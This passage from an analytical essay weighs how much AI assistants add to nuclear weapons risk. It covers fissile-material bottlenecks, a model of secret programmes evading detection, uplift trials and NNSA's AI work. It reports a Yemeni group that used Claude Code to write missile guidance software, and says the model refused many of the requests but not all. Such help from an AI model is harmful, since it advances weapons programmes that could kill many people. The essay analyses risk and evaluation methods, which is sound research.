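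These reports are a useful record of what specialists think, but they add less support than they seem to for the view that fissile material is the bottleneck. The participants started from the common view that material is harder to get than knowledge, and did not test it. Lackner and Kara also cite Wier and Bunn's article for the possibility that a non-state actor could build a crude device from public information, so the workshops can't count as independent confirmation of that article. The Frontier Model Forum paid for the series, and its member companies benefit from a conclusion that leaves most of the work to others. Lackner and Kara describe their research as independent, and there are good reasons to think the conclusion is right, but it would be more convincing from people with no stake in it.

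Wier and Bunn consider fissile material the main obstacle because they think a capable group could probably manage the rest, which makes the shortage less reassuring. If the sceptics are right that the rest is very hard, a group that obtained the material would still face other obstacles, and better information might ease one of them.

### Does information still matter?

The Belfer Center's 2016 report offers a formula for the threat of nuclear terrorism:

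Threat = (Intentions × Capabilities) – Mitigating Actions

Nobody can put real numbers into this formula, but it multiplies intention by capability, so a group with strong intentions and no capability poses no threat.

A group's chance of making a working nuclear device is its chance of getting enough fissile material multiplied by its chance of making a device that works once it has the material. If the first chance is zero, information about weapons makes no difference, and to that extent the argument that chatbots don't matter is sound.

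If the chance of getting the material is small but not zero, though, information still matters. In an invented example, a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of making a working device. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If better information doubled the second chance to 1 in 5, the overall chance would double to 1 in 5,000. Scarcity keeps both overall chances low, but it doesn't prevent the doubling. Whether that increase is worth worrying about depends on how bad the outcome would be, which here would be the destruction of part of a city.

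For most groups, the chance of obtaining fissile material is probably very close to zero. Islamic State, for example, searched for red mercury, a substance that doesn't exist. A chatbot or a newspaper could have told the buyers this and saved them some money, but they would still have had no uranium.

Information about weapons would be most useful to a group that already had fissile material, because the group would then need only knowledge, skill and equipment. Even so, something other than a lack of written information might hold it back, since Pakistan made slow progress after China reportedly gave it a design and uranium.

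Most governments that have fissile material also have enough experts. According to IPFM, states without nuclear weapons own about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which Japan owns 44.4. Japan also has an advanced nuclear industry and plenty of physicists. It has no nuclear weapons because its governments have decided against them, and a chatbot that explained weapon physics would hardly change that. The actor to worry about would be one with stolen or newly acquired material and too few experienced people. Such actors are rare, and no terrorist group is publicly known to be one, but a general claim that information does not matter would have to be true for them too.

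The inference also fails because getting the material depends partly on information. Thieves need to know something about their target, so participants in the Vienna workshops worried about public information on nuclear sites even though they thought material was the bottleneck. Know-how is a much larger part of the problem for a government that wants to produce its own material, as Iraq's failure showed, which is why the United States keeps the critical details of enrichment secret.

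Several of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed feared that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make secret enrichment easier. The interviewees also emphasised how hard it is to create and run a nuclear weapons enterprise, and the report presents a range of opinions rather than a consensus or a test of what AI can do. If the fear about enrichment proved justified, AI would ease the shortage of fissile material that is supposed to make it harmless. Governments with some industry would benefit first, while a terrorist group would still have no plant in which to use the advice.

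## What could an AI assistant add, and to whom?

An AI assistant may be a chatbot, which answers questions, or an agent, which works through a long task largely on its own, running programs and correcting its work as it goes. Both can help in several ways, some of which a weapons effort needs much more than others.

### Kinds of help

An assistant could most obviously help with reading. A search engine can already find almost any public document for someone who knows what to look for, and textbooks and review articles bring the important results together. An assistant is faster and takes less skill to use. The tests in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) included sets of simulated social media posts, typically 37,000 words long. A human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a set of that length.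 Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, assessed one in about 11 minutes. But someone still has to decide which public claims about nuclear weapons are true, and reading won't reveal measurements that governments have never released.

Universities, textbooks and recorded lectures already teach nuclear physics. An assistant adds something like a private tutor, who can explain a point in different ways until the student understands it. This would help a beginner far more than a physicist, though even a physicist may need a quick course in a neighbouring subject such as engineering. An assistant can't easily pass on tacit knowledge. David Allison and Stephen Herzog think AI may lower that barrier too, by guiding less experienced people through unfamiliar work, but their article doesn't test this.

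A group working in secret has few colleagues to catch its mistakes, so an assistant that checks for errors may be more useful to it than to an open project. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an example of this kind of checking, in which a user in China was writing a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. After each draft, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer, then revised the proposal to address the criticisms. Such a reviewer can find contradictions and gaps in an argument, but it can't tell whether a prediction is right when the evidence is secret, so it could not have settled the doubts about the Livermore design.

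AI assistants' help is best documented in writing software. Free code libraries, commercial engineering packages and hired programmers are already available without an assistant, which can do much of the programmers' work. But a program can run without errors and still give wrong results if its equations or data are wrong, and a newcomer has no nuclear test results to check it against.

Agents could also take over some of the management of a long project, which now requires clerks, planners and office software. In another of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow combined Claude with tools that operate a web browser. The system collected prices and supplier links for roughly 40 items per tender and merged the purchasing spreadsheets, which would have taken a clerk a long time. Nuclear programmes buy many things, so this is useful help. But it would have done little about the failures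 Hymans describes. If engineers were afraid to tell their ruler that a machine was broken, an agent might report it, but the ruler would still have to listen and someone would still have to repair the machine.

### Who would gain

A lone amateur would probably learn the most from an assistant but get no closer to a weapon. The amateur starts with public sources and a home computer, so almost any expert explanation is an improvement. But the amateur lacks nearly everything physical that a weapon requires, and someone who needs an assistant to explain the subject would have trouble noticing when the explanation is wrong.

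An organised group, such as Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, may have money and a few trained scientists. An assistant could fill some of the gaps in their training without the group having to recruit more people, any of whom might inform on it. That would weaken one of the obstacles behind John Mueller's scepticism. But using a company's chatbot gives the company a chance to notice the group. The group would also still need fissile material, which Aum never got.

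An AI assistant is most likely to change the outcome for a new state programme. Such a programme has engineers, land, a budget and perhaps a civilian nuclear industry, and its staff already do work in which software, error checking and purchasing matter. Their main shortage is often experience, which programmes have usually gained through trial and error, and an assistant might save them some of that. Libya's unused equipment suggests that the benefit could be limited, because advice, like equipment, is useful only to people competent to use it.

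An AI assistant would save an established nuclear power a lot of time and money. Since that government already has nuclear weapons, the result would be cheaper, newer or more specialised weapons, which raises concerns about arms races rather than the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Actor | What it already has | Where an assistant would help most | What would remain in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Public sources and ordinary software | Learning the subject | Almost everything physical, and no way to tell good advice from bad |
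| Organised group | Some money and a few specialists | Filling gaps in expertise | Fissile material, practical skill and the need for secrecy |
| New state programme | Territory, engineers and a budget | Software, error checking, planning and purchasing | Producing material, gaining experience, bad management and detection |
| Established nuclear power | Weapons, materials, test data and experienced designers | Faster simulation, design and manufacture | Production capacity and the need to prove that changes are safe and reliable |

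This ranking is a judgement. The available evidence says something about a few of the rows, but it doesn't measure the differences between them.

### A model of secret programmes and detection

Allison and Herzog have tried to put numbers on the case of a new state programme. They set technologies that help a government build weapons secretly, such as AI and 3D printing, against technologies that help others find out, such as satellites and sensors. Each side gets a score, and the model follows the gap between them:

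Relative Advantage Index = proliferators' score – detectors' score

The proliferators start at 20 and the detectors at 50, so the index starts at –30. The proliferators' score then rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. The detectors' score rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. When the scores are level, a secret programme has about an even chance of being caught. When the proliferators are well ahead, that chance falls to 10 per cent and stays there, on the assumption that no programme can be hidden completely. Governments attempt one secret programme every 20 years on average.

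The six scenarios combine three speeds of technological growth with two detection policies. One policy makes ordinary upgrades (5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7), and the other is a "moonshot" with larger and earlier upgrades (12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6). Each percentage is the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Scenario | Doubling time of enabling technology | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot |
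|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% |

Allison and Herzog then let governments' decisions to seek the bomb depend on their chances of success. If up to four times as many governments try when proliferators have a large lead, the risk under transformative AI rises to 76 per cent, or 59 per cent with the moonshot. They conclude that better detection can contain the risk from moderate progress in AI, but that very fast progress would also require limiting the technology or reducing governments' reasons to want the bomb.

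The model mostly converts a guess about when detection falls behind into a probability. Almost all of the results in the table follow from the date when the proliferators' score overtakes the detectors'. In the model, governments make 0.05 attempts a year from then on and 90 per cent go undetected, or 0.045 undetected attempts a year. With ordinary upgrades, the proliferators overtake after about 6.3, 4.4 and 1.1 years in the three scenarios, which leaves 3.7, 5.6 and 8.9 years of the decade. Multiplying by 0.045 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 expected undetected attempts, and the published figures are 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40.

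The ten-year limit also makes the moonshot look better than it is. Under limited AI, the moonshot appears to remove nearly all the risk, but the proliferators would overtake about four months after the decade ends, according to the same equations.

Allison and Herzog chose most of the inputs because they seemed plausible, including both starting scores, the ceiling, the size of the detection upgrades and the number of extra governments that might be tempted. The doubling times come from real trends in areas such as 3D printing, computer chips and AI models, but none of these measures a government's ability to hide a weapons programme. The rate of attempts has slightly better support. They assumed that ten capable states each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, or 0.05 programmes a year in total, and compared this with the secret programmes discovered since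 1991. Leaving out those that began before 1991 gives a similar rate of 0.06, but this is based on only two cases.

The same is true of the finding most relevant to the fissile material argument. Allison and Herzog write that design tasks get much faster while physics and the supply of material impose "hard stops". This view is reasonable, but their model can't confirm it, because they put the hard stop in themselves as a ceiling of 120 that stands in for limits on material. The equations don't represent uranium or plutonium separately, or distinguish a finished design from a working plant. Raising the ceiling to 140 increases the expected number of undetected attempts by about 15 per cent in the fast scenarios.

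An undetected attempt is also far from producing a weapon, as Iraq's programme showed. Allison and Herzog mention A. H. Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to absorb AI, as they did with earlier technologies. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because most countries will already have people who learned to use it well through commercial work. That's probably true, but Iraq and Libya lacked other skills.

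They present the model as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast. One useful result of the model is that, if AI is improving quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than making the upgrade twice as large.

### Missile software in Yemen

The nearest real evidence involves missiles. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software, which steers and steadies a missile in flight. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at several times the speed of sound.

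The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. Claude refused many of the requests, but not all. The group ran flight simulations and then test-fired the guided rocket.

Within hours of the test, the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong, so the test seems to have failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but says it could see only part of the programme. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

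This is good evidence that AI can stand in for a scarce kind of worker in a real weapons programme, at least well enough to reach a live test. It doesn't establish whether the software was any good, since a rocket can fail for reasons unrelated to its software. Nor is there evidence in the account that the two larger missiles got beyond software and plans. Nobody knows how far the group would have got with human programmers, so we can't tell how much difference the AI made. Anthropic's admission that its product helped a missile programme is more believable because it is embarrassing, but the company also benefits from showing that it can catch such users, and outsiders can't check the conversations.

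The help may be fairly new. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in an interview carried in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models were not as good at improving drone or missile software a year earlier.

Missile software is a favourable case for an AI assistant. Much of the work is programming, and much of the relevant code is public because civilian drones need it too. Engineers can also fire a rocket, study what went wrong and try again. A newcomer to nuclear weapons would have far less public code to start from and could hardly learn by repeated test explosions, each of which would use up scarce fissile material and probably alert other governments. The Yemen group could also get its hardware. According to Anthropic, the people in all four of its cases of weapons engineering already had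 the equipment and experience with it, so Claude added software to existing hardware. None of them needed a substance that only large industrial plants can make.

Some of it transfers to nuclear weapons. A government that wanted nuclear missiles would also need guidance software, and a nuclear programme involves other work that is mostly programming. The case also shows that people will trust AI with engineering that matters to them and come back to it after a failure.

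All six weapons cases that Anthropic published involved conventional arms. The wider report covers seven kinds of misuse, and nuclear weapons are not among them. The company may have found no nuclear cases, or it may have chosen not to publish them. The published cases fit with *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), which argued two years earlier that discussion of hypothetical nuclear, chemical and biological uses had drawn attention away from armed forces' existing use of AI for surveillance and targeting.

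### AI in official weapons laboratories

If AI helps most where data, materials and experts already exist, the clearest gains should be in the laboratories of the established nuclear powers. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to link the supercomputers of the US national laboratories and equip them with AI. A week later, according to FedScoop's *US nuclear security agency seeks information on AI for national security*, NNSA asked companies and universities how AI could speed up nuclear weapons development. It particularly wanted advice on using AI in classified settings and on preparing data.

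The Department of Energy's *AI*, an official page on its national security work, describes the intended uses. AI models that imitate slower simulations would let designers compare more options, and digital copies of existing weapons would help predict how they age. The department also hopes to find new materials and shorten manufacturing. In early 2026, NNSA was already using AI for more ordinary work, including matching data across systems, generating analysis and taking over some emergency operations work that would otherwise have needed a large team of programmers (FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*).

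The first concrete result was Aires Tide, an unarmed vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had developed the vehicle 15 times more cheaply and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing would allow. Two test drops from an aircraft had succeeded in May.

NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, described the work in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. An industry team spent most of a year installing the AI, a commercial model, on a secure supercomputer at Los Alamos. Engineers gave it the requirements, it produced thousands of options, and simulations on a second supercomputer, at Livermore, narrowed them down. The engineers then refined the design with the model, people made the final choice, and a large industrial machine printed the vehicle in metal.

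Williams adds that not just anyone can tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon and "expect to get anything useful out of it". His account supports this, because the model was only one part of a system that also included two of the world's most powerful computers, laboratory engineers and a specialised factory. An amateur could perhaps buy access to a similar model but not to the rest.

But Aires Tide is a weak test of what AI can add. AI, supercomputers and 3D printing all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from AI. Williams himself stresses the time saved by printing the whole body in one go. NNSA also has an incentive to publicise a success, and it has not published the comparison behind its figures. Williams says only that the saving per flight test is "perhaps" tenfold. The vehicle contains no nuclear explosive, so the project provides little evidence of how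 well AI would do with the work that NNSA keeps most secret.

But Williams also thinks AI and 3D printing get around a shortage of engineering talent, and he calls a machine the vehicle's principal designer. If AI can replace engineers, it might help a country with few of them more than a laboratory with many. A laboratory that already has data, factories and people to check the results can still use AI across more of its work, but a country without them might get more from each task that AI can do there.

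The laboratories also depend on industry for AI. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, Williams admits that the government can no longer set the pace of AI development because companies invest far more. NNSA has therefore authorised a cloud service run with Amazon to process secret and Restricted Data. Other governments can also buy or download capable models, so the American advantage lies mainly in what NNSA can add to those models.

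### Secret data and numerical precision

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and an expert in nuclear safety, doubts that a public chatbot could be much use to a weapons designer. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* gives her reasoning, which is aimed mainly at Anthropic's nuclear classifier. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a model that has never seen nuclear secrets can't reveal them. In a separate statement on military AI, Khlaaf calls the technology inaccurate, prone to making up its outputs and often right only about half the time. She was writing about choosing targets, but these faults would be even more serious in nuclear weapons work, where a small numerical error could ruin a design.

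The point about training data is strongest for facts that people can learn only by measurement, such as the results of a secret test, which a model can't deduce from an encyclopedia. It is weaker for anything that a good scientist could work out, since the Livermore physicists had no secret data either. Allison and Herzog say that models have already produced new mathematical proofs, in reply to sceptics who say that a model can't go beyond what it has read. Models have become much better at mathematics since then. The point about training data also doesn't apply to a government that can supply its own secret data, as NNSA plans to.

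Khlaaf is right that language models make arithmetic mistakes and state them confidently. But a model can write a program to do the calculation, and correct the program when the result looks wrong. Anthropic tested this with simulated drones. Each model wrote flight software to guide a drone to a vehicle, using ordinary programming libraries and the drone's own camera and sensors. It had 12 launches per trial, and after each launch it received the flight data and could revise its code.

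Claude Opus 5 reached a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 per cent of its launches and a moving one on 47 per cent. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 reached the parked vehicle on 5 per cent of its launches and never reached the moving one. Results depend so heavily on the model and the task that a single accuracy figure for "AI" means little. Khlaaf could still point out that Opus 5 succeeded on only 20 per cent of 540 launches across all nine settings. No model could consistently deal with camouflage, decoys or a vehicle that took evasive action.

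Even a perfect score would be little evidence about nuclear weapons, because the models improved by learning after every launch how far they had missed. Mathematics offers similar feedback, since a proof can be checked line by line. Someone designing a nuclear weapon without test data gets no such correction. Even flawless calculations might not describe a real explosion, which depends on how materials behave under conditions that only a few governments have measured. An assistant good at mathematics would remove many of the errors a newcomer could have found anyway, but leave the ones that only a test or secret data would expose.

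Anthropic accepts a similar limit for drones. It writes that nothing replaces tests with real hardware when a system has to work on a battlefield, and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint "for now".

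## How can the added risk be measured?

For a single attempt to build a nuclear weapon, marginal uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

Uplift = P(success with AI and the baseline) – P(success with the baseline alone)

Vaccaro and colleagues instead divide the first probability by the second, which gives the relative uplift. The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same case.

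### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An actor has to obtain fissile material, produce a sound design and construct the weapon. The chance of success at each step assumes that the actor has completed the earlier ones, so multiplying the three chances gives the overall chance. In this example, AI helps only with the design.

| Actor | Material | Design | Construction | Overall chance |
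|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without AI | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| Group with AI | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.00006 |
| State without AI | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| State with AI | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.388 |

AI doubles the group's chance of success, but the increase is only 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. The state's chance grows by only about 2 per cent of what it was, but that is an increase of 0.008, or 8 in 1,000, roughly 270 times the group's increase. A newspaper that reported only the relative changes would be accurate, but its readers would worry more about the terrorist group, even though AI had added far more to the risk from the state.

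If *m* is the chance of getting material, *c* is the chance of construction, and *d* and *d′* are the chances of a sound design without and with AI, then the absolute uplift is *m* × *c* × (*d′* – *d*). The relative uplift is *d′* ÷ *d*, because *m* and *c* cancel out. A bottleneck in material or construction therefore keeps the absolute uplift small but has no effect on the relative uplift.

The scarcity of fissile material also limits how much risk help with design can add. Even a perfect design would give the group an overall chance of only 0.0001, so help with design could never add more than 0.00007. People who dismiss chatbots because fissile material is scarce are right about this limit, provided that AI helps only with design. If it also raised the group's chance of construction from 0.1 to 0.15, the overall chance would triple instead of doubling. If it made the material easier to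 get, the limit would rise.

### From probability to harm

A government deciding what to worry about needs to know the expected harm as well as the chance that one attempt succeeds:

Expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

An analyst would work this out for each kind of actor, with AI and without it, and add up the differences. The harm per success varies a great deal. A terrorist group that built a device would probably use it, while most governments with nuclear weapons have never used them in war. In the example, if one explosion does the same harm whoever causes it, the state's larger uplift matters more only if the state has more than about a 1 in 270 chance of using its new weapon. A state's weapons could also do harm without exploding, for example by prompting its neighbours to build their own.

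AI could also change the number of attempts. If a helpful assistant made the project look feasible and twice as many groups tried, the expected harm would double even if none of them became more competent. Experimenters can't observe this effect when they recruit volunteers and assign them the task.

Saving time can matter even when an actor would have succeeded eventually. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that another government will discover a secret programme and stop it. A programme that takes ten years has a 35 per cent chance of finishing, and one that takes eight years has a 43 per cent chance. But completing the design early improves those odds only if the programme isn't still waiting for plutonium.

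### Twenty hurdles

John Mueller (2008) applies the same kind of multiplication to terrorism in *The Atomic Terrorist*, treating the steps of an attack as independent barriers. If a group has an even chance of clearing each of twenty barriers, its chance of clearing them all is 0.5 to the twentieth power, or about one in a million.

Mueller is right that a plan with many hurdles can easily fail, but the overall chance of success depends heavily on the odds of clearing each one, which nobody has measured. The overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion if the odds at each hurdle are one in three, and about one in 87 if they are four in five.

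Critics also reply that the hurdles are not independent, because a group able to clear one is more likely to clear the next. Suppose that one group in a hundred is very capable and has a 90 per cent chance at every hurdle, while the other 99 have slightly less than an even chance. About half of all the groups would clear the first hurdle, as Mueller assumes. But the weaker groups would soon drop out, and a group picked at random would have about a 1 in 800 chance of clearing every hurdle, more than a thousand times Mueller's figure.

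Groups can also learn from failure. If a group got a second try at every hurdle, with even odds each time, its chance of clearing each one would be three in four, and its chance of clearing all twenty would be about 1 in 315. This estimate is too high, since some failures, such as approaching an undercover police officer, end in arrest. Still, nobody knows enough to justify a figure as precise as one in a million.

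The calculation also shows how AI could matter in a long chain. If an assistant improved the odds at five of the twenty hurdles from one in two to three in four, the overall chance would rise more than sevenfold, but only to about 1 in 138,000, so the absolute increase would still be very small.

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that expert estimates of the annual chance of a nuclear terrorist attack ranged from Mueller's one in three billion to more than one in two. They explain that a probability can come from counting past events, as insurers do with car accidents, or from an expert's degree of belief. Terrorists have never set off a nuclear device, so these estimates rest on belief, and two experts can differ widely without either making a mathematical mistake. Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can meaningfully put a number on the risk, and that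 models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree and how terrorists might adapt to new security measures.

They may be slightly too pessimistic, because the historical record does count against the highest estimates. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the following year at about 20 per cent (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). If that had been the true annual chance, the probability of no explosion in the next 19 years would have been less than 2 per cent. But 19 years without an explosion are almost as likely if the annual chance is one in a thousand as if it is one in a million, and most of the current debate is about numbers in that range.

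Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, is a prominent critic of Mueller. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), he argues that the consequences would be so overwhelming that the difference between a 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance is relatively insignificant when deciding how to respond. This is hard to reconcile with his own formula, in which risk equals likelihood times consequences, because a chance twenty times higher then means twenty times the risk. His argument works if both figures would justify doing everything possible, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular chatbot has increased the risk.

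Nobody knows a terrorist group's baseline chance of success, so nobody can directly measure how much a chatbot would raise that chance in absolute terms. Researchers can measure how much a chatbot improves performance on particular tasks, and leave readers to combine the results with their own view of the remaining steps.

### Choosing the tasks

Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, offers a way to choose them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He lists five ways in which a language model could contribute to making weapons:

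- outlining a production process and what it requires
- helping a user solve technical problems along the way
- writing code to simulate a process or evaluate a design
- designing parts
- sending designs to a manufacturing service

For each of these, Stewart asks whether the model can produce anything relevant, and whether it adds something new or only repackages what is already online. He is particularly interested in whether a model can pass on tacit knowledge. He also asks whether blocking the output would be proportionate, legally required and practical as open models spread.

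He thinks an outline of a production process adds little, because books and websites probably contain it already, and he thinks blocking such answers would usually be disproportionate. He expected help with code and simulation to be among the most important kinds. Members of the missile programme in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, which suggests that he was right. His judgement that models could not produce working engineering designs now looks less accurate, since NNSA's engineers use one to generate options for a flight-test vehicle.

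Testers can use Stewart's framework to decide what to look for, but it doesn't include a way to measure it. Even a model that only repackages public information can save time, and measuring how much requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

### Four kinds of study

The cheapest method is a knowledge test, in which a model answers questions with known answers. Researchers can repeat it for every new model and compare the scores. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts usually write the questions, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Novices may therefore get much less out of a model than its high score suggests.

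Experts can grade work that has no single right answer, such as a long plan. But they judge how good the work looks on paper, and they may disagree. Even if they all agree, their grades can't show uplift without a comparison group. The US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four popular chatbots had given its investigators information that could help someone plan an attack. But according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the office made no controlled comparison with an ordinary search engine, so its test doesn't show how much the chatbots added.

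In a staged task, people work through a long job and researchers record how far they get. This reveals partial progress that a count of finishers would miss. It also shows where people get stuck, which helps distinguish an assistant that explains only the early steps from one that helps people finish.

A controlled trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the assistant, so that the two groups are alike on average in everything else. Random assignment is the best protection against mistaking the skill of people who choose to use AI for an effect of the AI. Trials are slow and expensive, and companies may have released much better models by the time the results appear. Researchers can combine a trial with grading or staged tasks.

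### A trial with biology novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues was the largest public one of its kind in a biology laboratory when its results were published in February 2026. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The assessors didn't know who had used AI, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

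That measure was completing the three central tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent).

AI may still have helped, because too few people in either group succeeded to measure its effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take roughly 350 people in each group.

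The other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but these aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because only people who complete one step can reach the next. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial to make up for the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

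Several details suggest why strong models helped beginners so little. The models often named the wrong materials for one task, and the AI group requested the correct ones no more often than the internet group. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that are hard to describe, which fits the argument about tacit knowledge. But cell growing was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and more than half the people without AI learned it from the internet.

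The trial is useful here mainly for its method. The researchers gave the control group ordinary tools, did not tell assessors who had used AI, and looked at partial progress. But they also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and let people attempt the tasks separately, so the trial did not test getting equipment or running a whole project. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

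The 1.4-fold figure also can't simply be applied to another kind of user. In the worked example, multiplying the group's 0.3 chance of a sound design by 1.4 gives 0.42, which is possible, but multiplying the state's 0.95 by 1.4 gives 1.33, and a probability can't exceed 1. Experts who already succeed most of the time have little room to improve, so a study of novices can't replace a study of experts.

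### The threshold exceedance framework

A trial also needs a rule for deciding how much uplift is enough to worry about. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights proposed one in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Testers would settle in advance who counts as a non-expert, which parts of a hypothetical attack the test covers, and what improvement over public tools counts as "material uplift".

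A trial of the framework used a model that had not yet been released. Some of the 527 non-experts wrote plans with only the internet, others had the model from the start, and a third group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Comparing the groups separates the model's effect on starting a plan from its effect on improving one, and in at least one field the two effects went in opposite directions. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

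The uplift counted as material only if a score improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans, which involved spreading radioactive material rather than causing a nuclear explosion, met this test.

The finding of no material uplift in the nuclear scenario applies only to getting hold of nuclear material and moving it, because the scenario did not cover designing or building a weapon. Graders rated the instruction in 26 per cent of the AI-assisted nuclear plans as equivalent to an expert's or better, yet participants with AI had no material advantage over people with a search engine. A test that measured only the quality of the output would therefore have wrongly indicated a material uplift.

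The rule for material uplift has its own weakness, because it can exclude large relative increases in the chance of success. Where graders estimate that chance from 0 to 100 per cent, an improvement must reach 10 percentage points to count. A rise from 1 per cent to 5 would not count, even though it is a fivefold increase and most analysts would want to know about it if the attack could kill many people. The rule filters out trivial or accidental differences, but a report should also give the relative change and the range of uncertainty, so that readers don't take "not material" to mean no increase at all.

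Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are predictions. The biology trial avoided this problem by having volunteers do the work, but they worked toward a harmless goal in a supervised laboratory, and nobody could run the same kind of trial with an attack.

### Why nuclear studies are harder still

Biologists can replace a dangerous virus with a safer relative and still test many of the same skills, but a nuclear explosion has no safe small-scale version. Researchers could not lawfully let volunteers build a weapon, and even a detailed design might be Restricted Data.

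The correct answers are also secret, and publishing test results could reveal some of them. If testers released a long list of a model's answers marked right or wrong, a reader could use it as a guide. Even a published average score might reveal something if the questions were known.

Few people are qualified to grade such work. Gupta and colleagues found 11 technical experts to grade their nuclear plans, and long experience with nuclear reactors was one way to qualify. That is reasonable for a scenario about nuclear material, but reactor experience would be a poor qualification for judging whether a weapon design would work.

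Government laboratories have the experts and classified information needed to judge a model's answers, and NNSA has run classified tests of AI models, but outsiders can learn only what officials choose to release. So little was released about the Nth Country Experiment that people still argue about its result sixty years later.

A state starting a new nuclear weapons programme is the most important actor to study and the hardest to recruit. No trial can reproduce such a programme, and a test with a few volunteers over several weeks will mostly show what happens near the beginning of a project.

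### What a safe study could report

A useful public study could test the skills that a weapons effort needs without involving weapons. Teams might design and build an unfamiliar but harmless machine from scattered sources, after the organisers had planted many errors in some of them. The teams would have to work out which claims to trust, write software to predict the machine's performance, buy the parts and make it work.

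The organisers could ask each team to record a prediction before its first test and say how confident it was. This would address a doubt about the Livermore design, whose creators could not tell how far to trust their own estimate. More accurate predictions from teams with AI would be evidence that an assistant helps people who can't run many tests, but if those teams only became more confident, it would be evidence that AI makes such people easier to fool.

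Many teams of novices and many teams of experienced engineers should take part, some in each group with AI and some without, because AI is likely to help the two groups in different ways. The organisers should first run a large pilot to check that the task isn't so hard that almost everyone fails, as happened in the biology trial. If many teams can finish the task, the time AI saves them would be as informative as the success rate.

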